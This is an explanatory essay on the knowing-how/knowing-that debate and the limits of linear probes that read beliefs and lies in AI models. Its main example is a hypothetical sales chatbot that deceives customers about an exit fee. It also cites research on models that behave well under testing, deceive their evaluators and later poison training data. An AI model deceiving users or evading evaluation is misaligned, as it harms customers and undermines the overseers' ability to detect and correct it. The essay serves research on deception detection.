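# Knowing How, Knowing That, and the Limits of Probing AI Models for Beliefs

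## What are knowing how and knowing that, and what does a probe look for?

Knowing that Paris is in France and knowing how to swim look like different kinds of knowledge. What a person knows in the first case is either true or false, whereas people show that they know how to swim by swimming. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how fundamental the difference is. The argument now matters in practice because researchers who want to know what an AI language model has "in mind" mostly search it for contents that are true or false, and some of what a model has learned may not come in that form.

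Suppose a telephone company sells contracts through a chat model. Whenever a customer hesitates, the model writes that they can leave at any time for free. The contract has an exit fee, but customers keep signing because they don't know about it. An investigator gets access to the numbers inside the model, builds a detector for "this statement is false", and confirms that it works on ordinary true and false sentences. But when she runs it on the sales chats, it doesn't flag any statement as false.

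It is not obvious what she has learned. The model may treat its claim about the fee as true, in which case it is wrong but not lying. It may register the falsehood in a form her detector misses. Or training, which rewarded whatever closed a sale, may have left the model with only a knack for closing sales, with no step at which it takes anything to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, raise the same difficulty with a smaller example. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might sincerely have come to believe it, or might have picked up a conditioned reflex.

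### Two kinds of knowledge

The content of knowing-that is a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of knowing that Ithaca is in New York State. Its examples of knowing-how include playing the piano and making a pie. Belief is one of several attitudes that somebody can take to a proposition. David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition is the same.

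Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is just a matter of knowing facts. The encyclopedia describes a learner who watches a swimmer while an instructor says, truthfully, that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner believes the instructor but may still be unable to swim. Gilbert Ryle, who started the modern debate, concluded that knowing-how is a separate kind of knowledge. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that it is a kind of knowing-that, roughly the knowledge that a certain method is a way to do something.

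If the intellectualists are right, the sales model's skill might consist in knowing that promising an easy exit is a way to get a hesitant customer to sign. A model could hold that proposition without holding the proposition "this statement is false", which is the only one the investigator looked for. So her detector might find nothing even if every skill is a piece of factual knowledge.

### What there is to read inside a model

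A language model is a long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes the activations afresh for each input. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3.

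The vector that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the vector, computes a result and adds it back. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers so far have added, and each contribution stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), each token's vector has 4,096 numbers.

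Chalmers uses an old distinction between standing beliefs, which a person holds all the time, and judgments, which are active at a given moment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its active judgments in its activations. He also allows for a thinner notion than human belief, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature. This lets researchers ask what a model represents as true without first deciding whether it has a mind. From here on, this report uses "belief" in that thinner sense.

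### The probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of another model. To build one for truth, researchers collect sentences they already know to be true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. They run each sentence through the language model, copy the residual-stream vector at one layer, often near the middle, and use a standard fitting procedure to choose a weight for each number in the vector. The probe scores a new sentence by multiplying each number in its vector by the corresponding weight, then adding up the results and a constant. If the fitting went well, true sentences score high and false ones low. Neither training nor using the probe changes the language model.

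Researchers test a probe on sentences that were not used to fit it. If it performs well on them, they call the information linearly decodable. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), an engineering paper about running probes in live systems, the residual stream has become the standard place to apply them. Probes are also cheap to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added cost, whereas using a second language model of similar ability to check every exchange could double the total cost.

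Safety researchers want probes for beliefs and lies because observing a model's behaviour may not be enough to detect them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in somebody in order to bring about some outcome. A model that could do this, and could tell when it was being tested, might behave well in the test and badly after release. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, describes the sequence it fears most: a model becomes deceptively misaligned, its evaluators miss this because the model deceives them, and once in use it does harm, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable lie detector would expose the deception during evaluation, while developers can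 still retrain the model and test it again.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, which demand different levels of reliability. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it is useful even if it only picks up something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope, unlike the weak one, requires the detector to read beliefs. It must support statements like "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence, so that a safety argument can rest on them.

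The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A radiology paper, *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), showed that it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a probe that detects deception, it is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive replies the scores 9, 7 and 4, and two honest replies the scores 6 and 2. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except the pair of 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every pair backwards, so it has found a difference between the two kinds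 of reply but attached the wrong sign to it.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks replies. Anyone who uses a probe to raise an alarm must also pick a threshold, and in the example a threshold of 10 would flag no replies. The investigator whose detector raised no alarm should first check whether the threshold was too high.

### Unstated, unreadable, absent

People who call a skill "tacit" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

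The mildest is that the skill is *unstated*, meaning the model cannot put it into words. The sales model, for example, cannot accurately explain how it wins over hesitant customers. A model that can explain its method but gives an evasive answer does not have an unstated skill in this sense.

A skill is *unreadable* if no linear probe finds a proposition that matches it. Information can also be present in the activations, in a form that a probe can easily detect, without showing up in the model's answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) measures what a probe can detect separately from what the model answers, so the two results can disagree. The experimenters inject one of nine sentences into a model's activations, then measure whether a linear probe on a later layer can tell which sentence was injected and which number from 1 to 9 the model favours as its own answer.

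If a proposition is unreadable, it nearly follows that it is also unstated. A model that can correctly answer "yes" or "no" when asked about the proposition must, at the end of its calculation, give one of those words a higher score than the other. Apart from a rescaling step, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so a linear reading of the answer exists, at least at that point. But a probe on the sales chats could miss a proposition that would show up clearly if the prompt asked about it. Calling the proposition unreadable without qualification means that probes fail both in the sales chats and when the prompt asks about it.

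The strongest claim is that the proposition is *absent*, meaning that the network doesn't encode it in any form, in its weights or its activations. A probe then has nothing to detect, though a flexible enough probe can sometimes learn to sort the examples by itself and so appear to find the proposition. But a failed probe does not show absence. If a network tracked falsehood with two numbers, and a statement counted as false exactly when one was positive and the other negative, a probe that multiplied the numbers would detect falsehood every time, but no probe that took a weighted sum of them could. The proposition might also be a standing belief in Chalmers's sense, stored in the weights but inactive during the chat, so a probe on activations would miss it.

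By these definitions, the investigator has shown only that one probe, trained on one set of sentences, failed to find the proposition. She has not shown that the proposition is unreadable, which would mean that no linear probe could find it. She is even further from showing that it is absent, which she could hardly do without understanding how the model produces its sales talk.

A model with no internal representation of a claim may still believe it, depending on what belief requires. Some philosophers hold that an agent believes something only if it has an internal structure that expresses it. Smith and colleagues prefer a looser view, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it will do by crediting it with the belief. On their view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for belief, but it isn't necessary. Two people could therefore agree that the sales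 model doesn't encode "this statement is false" anywhere and still disagree about whether it believes the statement is false.

### Probing for a belief and probing for an act

What a probe detects depends on the labels in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of simple linear probes that differ mainly in those labels. A truth probe's labels record facts about the world, such as whether a city is in a particular country. Researchers hope the probe will then track what the model takes to be true.

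The label for a lie probe depends on both the model's statement and its belief, because researchers in this field define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. They therefore have to establish the belief before they can label the statement. Von Klinski and colleagues ask the model each question five times in its ordinary assistant role, with no incentive to lie, and count a consistent answer as its default belief. For the sales model, that would mean asking about the exit fee outside any sales conversation.

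Deception probes have a broader target, since a model can mislead without writing a false sentence. The sales model might write only that plenty of customers switch plans mid-year, which is true, and leave out the fee. A truth probe that didn't flag that sentence would be working correctly. To catch this kind of deception, the investigator needs training examples labeled by whether the model misled the customer, rather than by whether each sentence is true. A probe's name is not a reliable guide to what it detects. Von Klinski and colleagues observe that some "deception probes" are in effect lie detectors because of the data used to train them.

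Google already uses probes for acts commercially, to guard against misuse of its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues describe ones that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The labels for these probes record what a user is trying to do, not what the model believes.

So a probe could detect a skill even when it could not detect any belief. Chalmers illustrates this with a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and named "sycophancy" because it was active when the model flattered people. He notes that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal "I will be sycophantic"; sycophancy is more like a character trait. If the investigator trained a second probe on misleading and honest sales chats, and it worked on new ones, she could use it to flag misleading chats and stop the sales. That may be enough for the weak hope,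 but she would not know whether the model had ever taken its claim about the fee to be false.

An act probe can work only if the misleading chats have something in common inside the model. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, use "simple correspondence" for the easiest case, in which one internal variable matches one state of the kind people describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. Their example is a direction in the activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so reading the direction amounts to reading the decision to refuse. They see no good reason to expect every such state to work this way. Smith and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer could fairly call some of the replies deceptive, but no classifier could learn from the table's internals to identify the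 other deceptive ones, because the entries would share no pattern. Smith and colleagues offer the table only as an illustration, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate, purpose-built mechanisms. If so, a probe trained on chats about exit fees could miss the same model misleading customers about roaming charges.

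## Does knowing how to do something consist in knowing facts?

Whether a search for propositions could find the sales model's skill depends partly on what skills consist of. Gilbert Ryle told the Aristotelian Society in November 1945 that they do not consist of known facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a good chess player who tells a bad one everything he knows about the game, including rules, tactical maxims and tricks. The bad player learns to recite it all on demand, but he may still play badly because the right maxim doesn't occur to him when he needs it, or because he cannot see how it applies to the position in front of him. Ryle concludes that nobody could have made him a good player just by telling him more truths.

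Ryle thought that a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner. He argued against the view that she first considers a proposition about what to do and then carries it out. Similarly, a dancer's grace lies in how she moves and requires no extra movements, inner or outer.

### The regress

The chess players make Ryle's view plausible, but he thought he could prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his proof from three premises:

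1. Whoever does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate it.

Suppose a human salesman calms a hesitant customer. By the first premise, he employs his knowledge of how to calm customers. By the second, this is knowledge of a proposition, for example that mentioning a free exit calms them. By the third, he has to contemplate that proposition. But contemplating is also something he does, so he must employ knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of a further proposition, which he must also contemplate, and so on. He would have to contemplate infinitely many propositions before he could speak. Since people do calm customers, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the second, which is intellectualism.

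His critics blamed the regress on the other two premises. Carl Ginet in 1975, and Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson in 2001, objected that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips does not. With the premise restricted to intentional actions, the regress stops as soon as somebody contemplates a proposition unintentionally. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, but she need not set out to think about it. Alva Noë suggested that she might contemplate it intentionally but unconsciously. That is possible, but the argument needs it to happen every time anybody uses any knowledge, and there seems to be little reason to believe that it does.

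Ginet also rejected the third premise. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of leaving a room. He knows that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, and he shows that he knows it by doing so automatically, without putting the proposition to himself. If factual knowledge can guide an action in this way, then the lack of any preceding thought doesn't show that a skill is something other than factual knowledge.

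This reply seems to defeat the argument as stated, though some scholars think Ryle meant to show only that skilled people need not stop to consider propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* likewise warns against using his argument to reject inner *states* of grasping a proposition, since his target was the *act* of considering one. This distinction matters for probing. In Chalmers's terms, when Ginet opens the door, he may make no judgment about the knob but still have a standing belief about it.

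A second version of the regress does not rely on contemplation. Its weaker third premise is that whoever uses knowledge of a proposition also uses knowledge of how to use it, and that the two are separate states. The salesman knows that mentioning a free exit calms people, but he also has to know how to use this fact. If that is knowledge of a second fact, he has to know how to use the second fact too, and so on. Ryle made a similar point about the bad chess player, who would not get better at applying his maxims by learning more truths about how to apply them.

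Intellectualists have two replies to Ryle's regress argument. The first is that using a fact is often more like a reflex than an action, so it needs no know-how of its own. Following Robert Stalnaker, they add that being able to use a piece of information is part of knowing it. The second, from Stanley, is that if using a fact always takes further know-how, Ryle must explain why using know-how doesn't, or he faces the same regress. Both replies have some force, but the first concedes something to Ryle, because it makes an ability part of factual knowledge.

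Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 with performances that are intelligent but not intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing. People can be good or bad at bringing the right fact to mind at the right time. If doing it well always takes know-how, and know-how is always knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that remembering the blind spot "manifests" know-how only in the sense of being evidence of it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how the driver came to remember in time, which the bad chess player could not do.

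### The student who cannot infer

Ryle took another regress from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In it, a tortoise accepts two steps of a proof in Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because it hasn't yet granted (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise demands another premise of this kind each time, and months later Achilles is still writing them down.

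Ryle's version of Carroll's story replaces the stubborn tortoise with a pupil who is sincerely stuck. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him, as one more fact, that the premises imply the conclusion. The pupil accepts this and recites it, but he is still stuck. According to Ryle, he lacks the ability to get from some facts to others, and no additional fact will give it to him.

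Stanley answers that the pupil cannot have understood the premises, since anyone who grasps what "if" means is disposed to draw the inference. This answer relies on a disputed theory of meaning, which his co-author Williamson has criticised at length. An intellectualist could also say that the pupil knows the rule but doesn't represent it in a practical way, an idea that needs explaining and comes up again below.

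Both sides can accept that a list of sentences, like the one in the notebook, doesn't infer anything. Something has to take A and B and produce Z, and a sentence that describes this step doesn't carry it out, just as saving more files to a disk doesn't make up for a missing processor. (The philosopher Martin Davies has a notion of tacit knowledge for rules that operate in a system without being written there.) So a complete list of the propositions that a language model holds would still leave out some of what it can do. This doesn't settle whether closing a sale is among the things left out.

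### Knowing that this is a way to do it

Most philosophers sided with Ryle until 2001, when Stanley and Williamson gave intellectualism a new form based on grammar. If Leslie knows *where* her bicycle is, there is some place such that she knows her bicycle is there. If she knows *who* rode it last, there is some person such that she knows that this person did. Stanley and Williamson proposed to treat "how" the same way. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes their definition: "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is true if and only if there is some relevant way *w* such that Hannah knows that *w* is a way for Hannah to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". The way has to be one that Hannah could use herself, but she only needs to know one, just as a cook with one recipe knows how to make pasta.

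Critics replied that other languages behave differently. The French say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russians can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't know how to do it, because the two halves of the sentence use different verbs for knowing. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, thinks the Russian sentence only contrasts knowing how people in general could play with knowing how to play oneself. But Pavese, an intellectualist, also thinks the best case for intellectualism isn't linguistic. That must be right where probes are concerned, because even if the theory fitted every language, we would learn what people mean by "knows how" but much less about what goes on inside someone who knows how.

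The definition needs its second part because the learner at the swimming pool satisfies the first part with only what her instructor told her, and she would still drown.

Stanley later proposed a simpler treatment of the non-swimmer who is told "You could swim like that." The sentence may mean that she could do it after some lessons or that she could do it as she is now, and perhaps she knows only the first. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim, as she is now. Yet she too would drown if somebody threw her into the pool. So intellectualists seem to need the practical mode of presentation, and they have to explain what it is.

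A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and we can think about the same thing in more than one way. For example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realises that he is following himself. He knew all along that the person making the mess had a leaking bag, but he checks his own cart only once he thinks of that person as "me". Stanley and Williamson held that, similarly, thinking of a way of swimming practically is a distinct way of thinking about the same thing and brings distinct dispositions with it.

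Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, doubts the comparison. Suppose Joe can wiggle his ears and Fred can't. Someone reliable shows them both a way of doing it and tells them, truly, that it is a way for them to wiggle their ears. It is natural to say that the shopper was thinking of the culprit in the wrong way, but nobody would say that Fred could wiggle his ears if he thought about the wiggling differently.

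### Programs and keyboards

Carlotta Pavese's *Practical Senses* (2015) tries to explain what makes a representation practical by modeling practical modes of presentation on the meanings of computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations the machine can execute and ways of combining them. On this account, someone represents a task practically when they represent all its parts through instructions they can carry out, so anyone who represents swimming this way can swim. The learner at the pool can describe the stroke, but her description breaks down into movements she cannot yet perform.

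Pavese's *Practical Representation* illustrates this with four electronic keyboards that all play the same four notes. On the first, the player presses four keys. The second has an extra button that plays two of the notes in sequence, the third has one that plays three, and on the fourth a single red button plays the whole tune. Each keyboard represents the tune through a different set of elementary commands. When people practise, a series of movements that began as separate commands similarly turns into one command, which psychologists call chunking. Two people can therefore represent the same task in different ways, and so can one person before and after a month of practice.

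John Koethe objected in 2002 that the talk of practical modes tacitly reintroduces know-how. Stanley and Williamson seem to accept that a person who knows how to do something, and has nothing in her way, is able to do it. Suppose Hannah knows, practically, that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, but doesn't know how to carry out *w*. Then she might be unable to ride even though nothing is stopping her, and by their principle she wouldn't know how to ride. So knowing it "practically" must include knowing how to carry out *w*, which makes the definition of know-how circular.

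An intellectualist might drop the principle about obstacles, but Glick says this makes it harder to see what the practical mode contributes to successful action. Or she might accept Koethe's point and insist that know-how is still a kind of factual knowledge. Glick thinks this doesn't follow. Anyone who regrets that something happened also believes that it happened, but that doesn't show that regret is a kind of belief. In the same way, know-how might always come with knowledge of a fact without being knowledge of that fact. Glick also asks whether the practical mode explains know-how or depends on it. A pianist can think of an intricate run of notes as "these movements" while playing it, but perhaps only because she already knows how to play it.

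Pavese's model avoids the circle. It explains the ability to play the tune by the ability to press the keys, and a keyboard doesn't need to know the tune for its keys to work. At the bottom there are operations that the system simply executes, which is also what was missing from Achilles's notebook. So this version of intellectualism brings ability in openly. (Many intellectualists had wanted to keep it out, on the grounds that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play.)

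A follower of Ryle could still ask what the proposition adds to the explanation. A system with the right instructions in the right order will perform the task, whether or not we describe the instructions as its way of grasping a fact. Pavese grants that we can explain how a keyboard works without saying it represents anything, but argues that human motor commands are different.

### Susie and Joe

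Nearly everyone agrees that ability alone is not enough for know-how. In a 2003 example from Katherine Hawley, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susie smokes because she thinks it will annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. Susie succeeds whenever she tries, but she doesn't seem to know how to annoy Joe. A natural explanation is that she cannot annoy him intentionally.

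Intellectualists base their main non-linguistic argument on cases like this. Both sides agree that if somebody does something intentionally, she knows how to do it. On many theories of action, she also needs a plan, which involves a true belief about the means. A lucky guess doesn't seem to be enough, since a person who cuts the right wire by chance hasn't defused the bomb intentionally. So people who act intentionally have both know-how and knowledge of the means. Intellectualists say the simplest explanation is that the know-how at least partly consists in that knowledge.

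Pavese uses another case to argue that understanding a set of rules is not enough. Miriam, blind from birth, has learned the rules of chess in algebraic form without hearing of the game. She regains her sight and is shown a chessboard. She sees two ways to match her rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the roles of the king and queen. She understands both sets of rules perfectly, but she can't intentionally play chess until somebody tells her which set is chess, and what she is missing looks very much like a fact.

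Kieran Setiya's objection concerns the simplest actions. A man who was paralysed may try to clench his fist, and succeed, without believing that he has recovered. He clenches it intentionally without believing that he can. Intellectualists answer that he must have had some confidence, which can count as probabilistic knowledge. Even if they are right, Glick's point about regret applies here too. The argument makes it likely that know-how comes with factual knowledge, at least in planned actions, but it is weaker evidence that the know-how *is* that knowledge.

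The sales model might be more like Susie than like a con artist. It may not represent whatever closes its sales as a means to anything. Pavese separates skills from knacks, and mentions somebody who can reliably stop babies crying with no idea how. Ryle similarly contrasts the drilled circus seal with the trained pupil, who can judge and correct his own performance. If the model has only a knack, its customers lose just as much money, but an intellectualist can say that it doesn't know how to deceive them, so she has no reason to expect it to represent a proposition about how to do it.

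### The patient who improved without remembering

The best-known scientific evidence against intellectualism comes from H.M., a man with severe epilepsy. To treat it, surgeons removed the hippocampus and some surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could form no new memories of facts or events, and he had lost access to those from the few years before the operation. Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he learned to trace the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing it only in a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his tracing improved over ten trials. He couldn't retain any new facts about the task from one trial to the next, so remembering such facts can't explain his improvement.

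Psychologists distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts that people can state, from procedural memory, which people show by performing a skill. Some philosophers argue from the case of H.M. that some know-how requires no knowledge of propositions. They reason that the two systems are separate, and that motor know-how belongs entirely to the procedural system and all knowledge of propositions to the declarative one.

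Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer pointed out in 2013 that at the start of each trial, H.M. couldn't intentionally perform the task until somebody told him what it was. They argued that his know-how therefore also had a declarative part, which the experimenters supplied each time. The objection succeeds against the claim that his know-how was purely procedural, but it doesn't explain why his performance improved when he still needed the same instructions at every trial. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept a weaker conclusion, that there is more to know-how than declarative knowledge.

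An intellectualist can also question whether knowledge of propositions has to be declarative. Jerry Fodor accused some of Ryle's followers of confusing knowledge with the ability to explain. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how he fights left-handers, but can act it out and say "This is the way I fight against a southpaw". He seems to know that this is how he does it. Pavese goes further and argues that the procedural system holds practical representations, which are instructions built from movements the body can execute. H.M.'s case is good evidence that a human brain can hold skills separately from facts the person can state. But it doesn't settle what form the skills are stored in, so it cannot rule out that they involve propositions.

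### Beliefs that come cheap

Ball players give a different kind of trouble, because they sincerely deny what they do. A player who is about to catch a ball moves her eyes ahead of it one or more times during its flight. This is part of how she catches it. Yet players believe that they keep their eyes on the ball the whole time. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson argued in 2016 that the players know how to catch a ball without having the beliefs about it that intellectualism requires. (Language models also misdescribe their own methods, as a later section shows.)

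Pavese replies that someone can hold both a true and a false belief about their own method. People can believe incompatible things about one person when they mistake him for two, and a mind may keep its beliefs in separate compartments. The player could therefore correctly believe that *this* way of tracking the ball tends to work, and wrongly believe that it involves staring at the ball throughout.

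That reply works best with an undemanding notion of belief, such as Stalnaker's. On his account, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the proposition, together with one's other beliefs, were true. Suppose Athena intentionally catches balls by a certain method, game after game. She is disposed to act in a way that gets her what she wants if the method is a way to catch a ball, so on this account she believes that it is, whatever she says when asked.

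This answers the objection from the ball players, but it makes intellectualism much less bold than it sounded. To believe something, a person no longer has to be able to acknowledge it or have it in mind at the time. Stalnaker suggests that intellectualists about know-how should be anti-intellectualists about belief and knowledge.

Others go further and argue that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how. Ryle comes close to this. He imagines someone who has memorised a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. If this person then learns how far Nettlebed is from Henley on the same road, but cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, they no longer really know the distance they can recite. They have it in "museum-possession" and not in "workshop-possession". Longworth (2025) reads Ryle as holding that factual knowledge is a capacity to act or react in the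 light of what one knows. Stephen Hetherington argues more explicitly that knowing a fact is the ability to represent it accurately in various ways, for example by answering questions about it or reasoning from it.

This account may get the explanation backwards, since we normally say that somebody could give the right answer because she knew it. But Ryle's example of road distances is a useful warning for anybody who reads information out of a network, because the network may hold a fact that it never uses.

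### What a probe would find

These philosophers were not writing about probes, but their views have consequences for probing. Suppose the investigator stops looking for "this statement is false" and looks instead for the proposition that an intellectualist might say the sales model knows: "promising a free exit is a way for me to get this customer to sign". She fits a linear probe to true and false sentences about sales techniques and runs it on the chats.

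Modern intellectualists don't hold the view that Ryle attacked, on which the model would have to consider this proposition before every pitch. Ginet answered the regress by saying that knowledge can guide action without anyone considering it. If the view Ryle attacked were correct, there would be something in the activations to find, though the probe would still miss it if the model encoded it in a non-linear form.

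Stanley and Williamson's 2001 view helps her less. A language model may well encode the proposition the way the learner at the pool knows about swimming, from descriptions. The probe, which was trained on descriptions, might detect that, but she would learn nothing about whether the model can sell. The practical version, if Pavese is right about its form, would consist of instructions in terms of the model's own elementary operations. The theory doesn't imply that these instructions lie along the same direction in the activations as the sentence from a sales manual, or along any single direction. They might be in the weights, which a probe on activations doesn't measure. And if something like chunking happens in training, two equally persuasive models could represent the same trick differently, as the four keyboards do the tune, and a probe fitted to one might fail on the other.

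Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, offer a version that leaves more room for probes. They were answering the objection that skilled people cope with situations they have never met, for which they can hardly have stored the right fact. They argue that a skill is a disposition to *form* knowledge as the situation requires. A good conversationalist knows at one point that she should speak now, and shortly afterwards that she should stop. On this view, the sales model need not hold a standing proposition about free exits, so the theory could be true even if a probe for that general maxim failed completely. The model would instead form a series of short-lived propositions during a chat, such as that this customer is wavering now, and a probe trained on chats might detect some of them.

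On Stalnaker's notion of belief, intellectualism predicts nothing about what probes will find. If we can credit the model with wanting to close sales, and it reliably closes them by promising a free exit, then it believes that promising a free exit is a way to close sales. This implies nothing about its internals, since even an enormous table of stored replies, like the one Smith and colleagues imagine, could meet that condition. So a person could consistently hold that all know-how is knowledge of propositions and that this network does not contain the proposition in the strong sense.

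Ryle's view doesn't imply that the probe will fail. He denied that the skill consists in holding the proposition and that a skilled performer needs to consider it, but he didn't deny that she might also hold it. He thought that skilled performances are governed by principles, which people can extract afterwards and write down, as Aristotle did for reasoning. A model that has read many sales manuals may encode their maxims whether or not they affect how it sells. If the investigator's probe gave a positive result on every misleading chat, a Rylean could say that she had found only something that accompanies the skill.

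She would get better evidence by removing the encoded proposition and checking whether the model still closed sales. If it closed them as before, the result would favor Ryle's view, at least for that proposition. If sales collapsed, the result would give intellectualists some support. A Rylean could still object, because a skill can depend on a fact without consisting in it. Even the best chess player, for example, needs to know where the pieces are.

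## Can a system act on a fact that it nowhere stores?

An investigator can remove a proposition from a network only if the network stores it somewhere. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1978), Daniel Dennett describes a system that may not meet this condition. A designer of chess programs had complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was apt, because opponents could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

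Such a habit could arise if the program scores positions higher when its pieces have more squares to move to. The queen starts the game behind its own pawns and cannot move, but from the middle of an open board it can reach 27 squares. The program will therefore tend to bring the queen out, although nobody wrote a rule about queens.

Dennett was reviewing a book by Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking is a process that operates on sentence-like representations. On Fodor's view, a belief can cause an action only if something inside the thinker expresses it. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that the chess program is no exception. The program has to represent its data, such as where the pieces stand, because its computations operate on them. It need not represent the rules for processing the data, since these may be built into the way it works. Some rules have to be built in, or the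 machine would do nothing, like Achilles's notebook. Fodor agreed that the thought about the queen never occurs in the program, but then it never causes a move either, so his theory doesn't require anything inside the program to express it.

The two philosophers could therefore agree about how the machine works. Dennett suspected that many human beliefs are like the belief about queens attributed to the program, but Fodor denied this for any belief used in reasoning.

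Fodor's distinction suggests that the investigator might find nothing in the sales model that expresses the rule "Promise a free exit to anyone who hesitates", because the rule could be built in. She can still look for a representation of this customer's hesitation, since the rule operates on that fact and the model has to represent it in some form. The model doesn't have to represent the exit fee, because a process can lead from hesitation to a promise without using the contract's terms. The model could therefore make a false promise without representing anything that makes it false.

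### Sixteen statements in one small network

Fodor's picture fits a conventional chess program, which keeps the position of each piece in its own place in memory. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that neural networks may not store even their data separately like this. They trained a tiny network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true, and it learned all sixteen. Its sixteen input units together encoded a statement and fed into four hidden units, which fed into one output unit. The output was supposed to be close to 1 for a true statement and close to 0 for a false one.

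Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network on a set of statements that included "Dogs have fur". No part of the network stored that statement, because the same weights helped to produce every answer. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout, and no identifiable piece of it corresponded to the extra statement.

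Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that the way their network works conflicts with the ordinary idea of belief, on which beliefs are separate things with separate effects. In one example, a butler tells a detective that he slept at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. The detective has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would expose the lie, and it makes sense to ask which one he used. The same question about the network seems to make no sense, since everything it has learned is involved in everything it does. They concluded that *if* human memory works like their network, people do not have beliefs as we ordinarily think of them.

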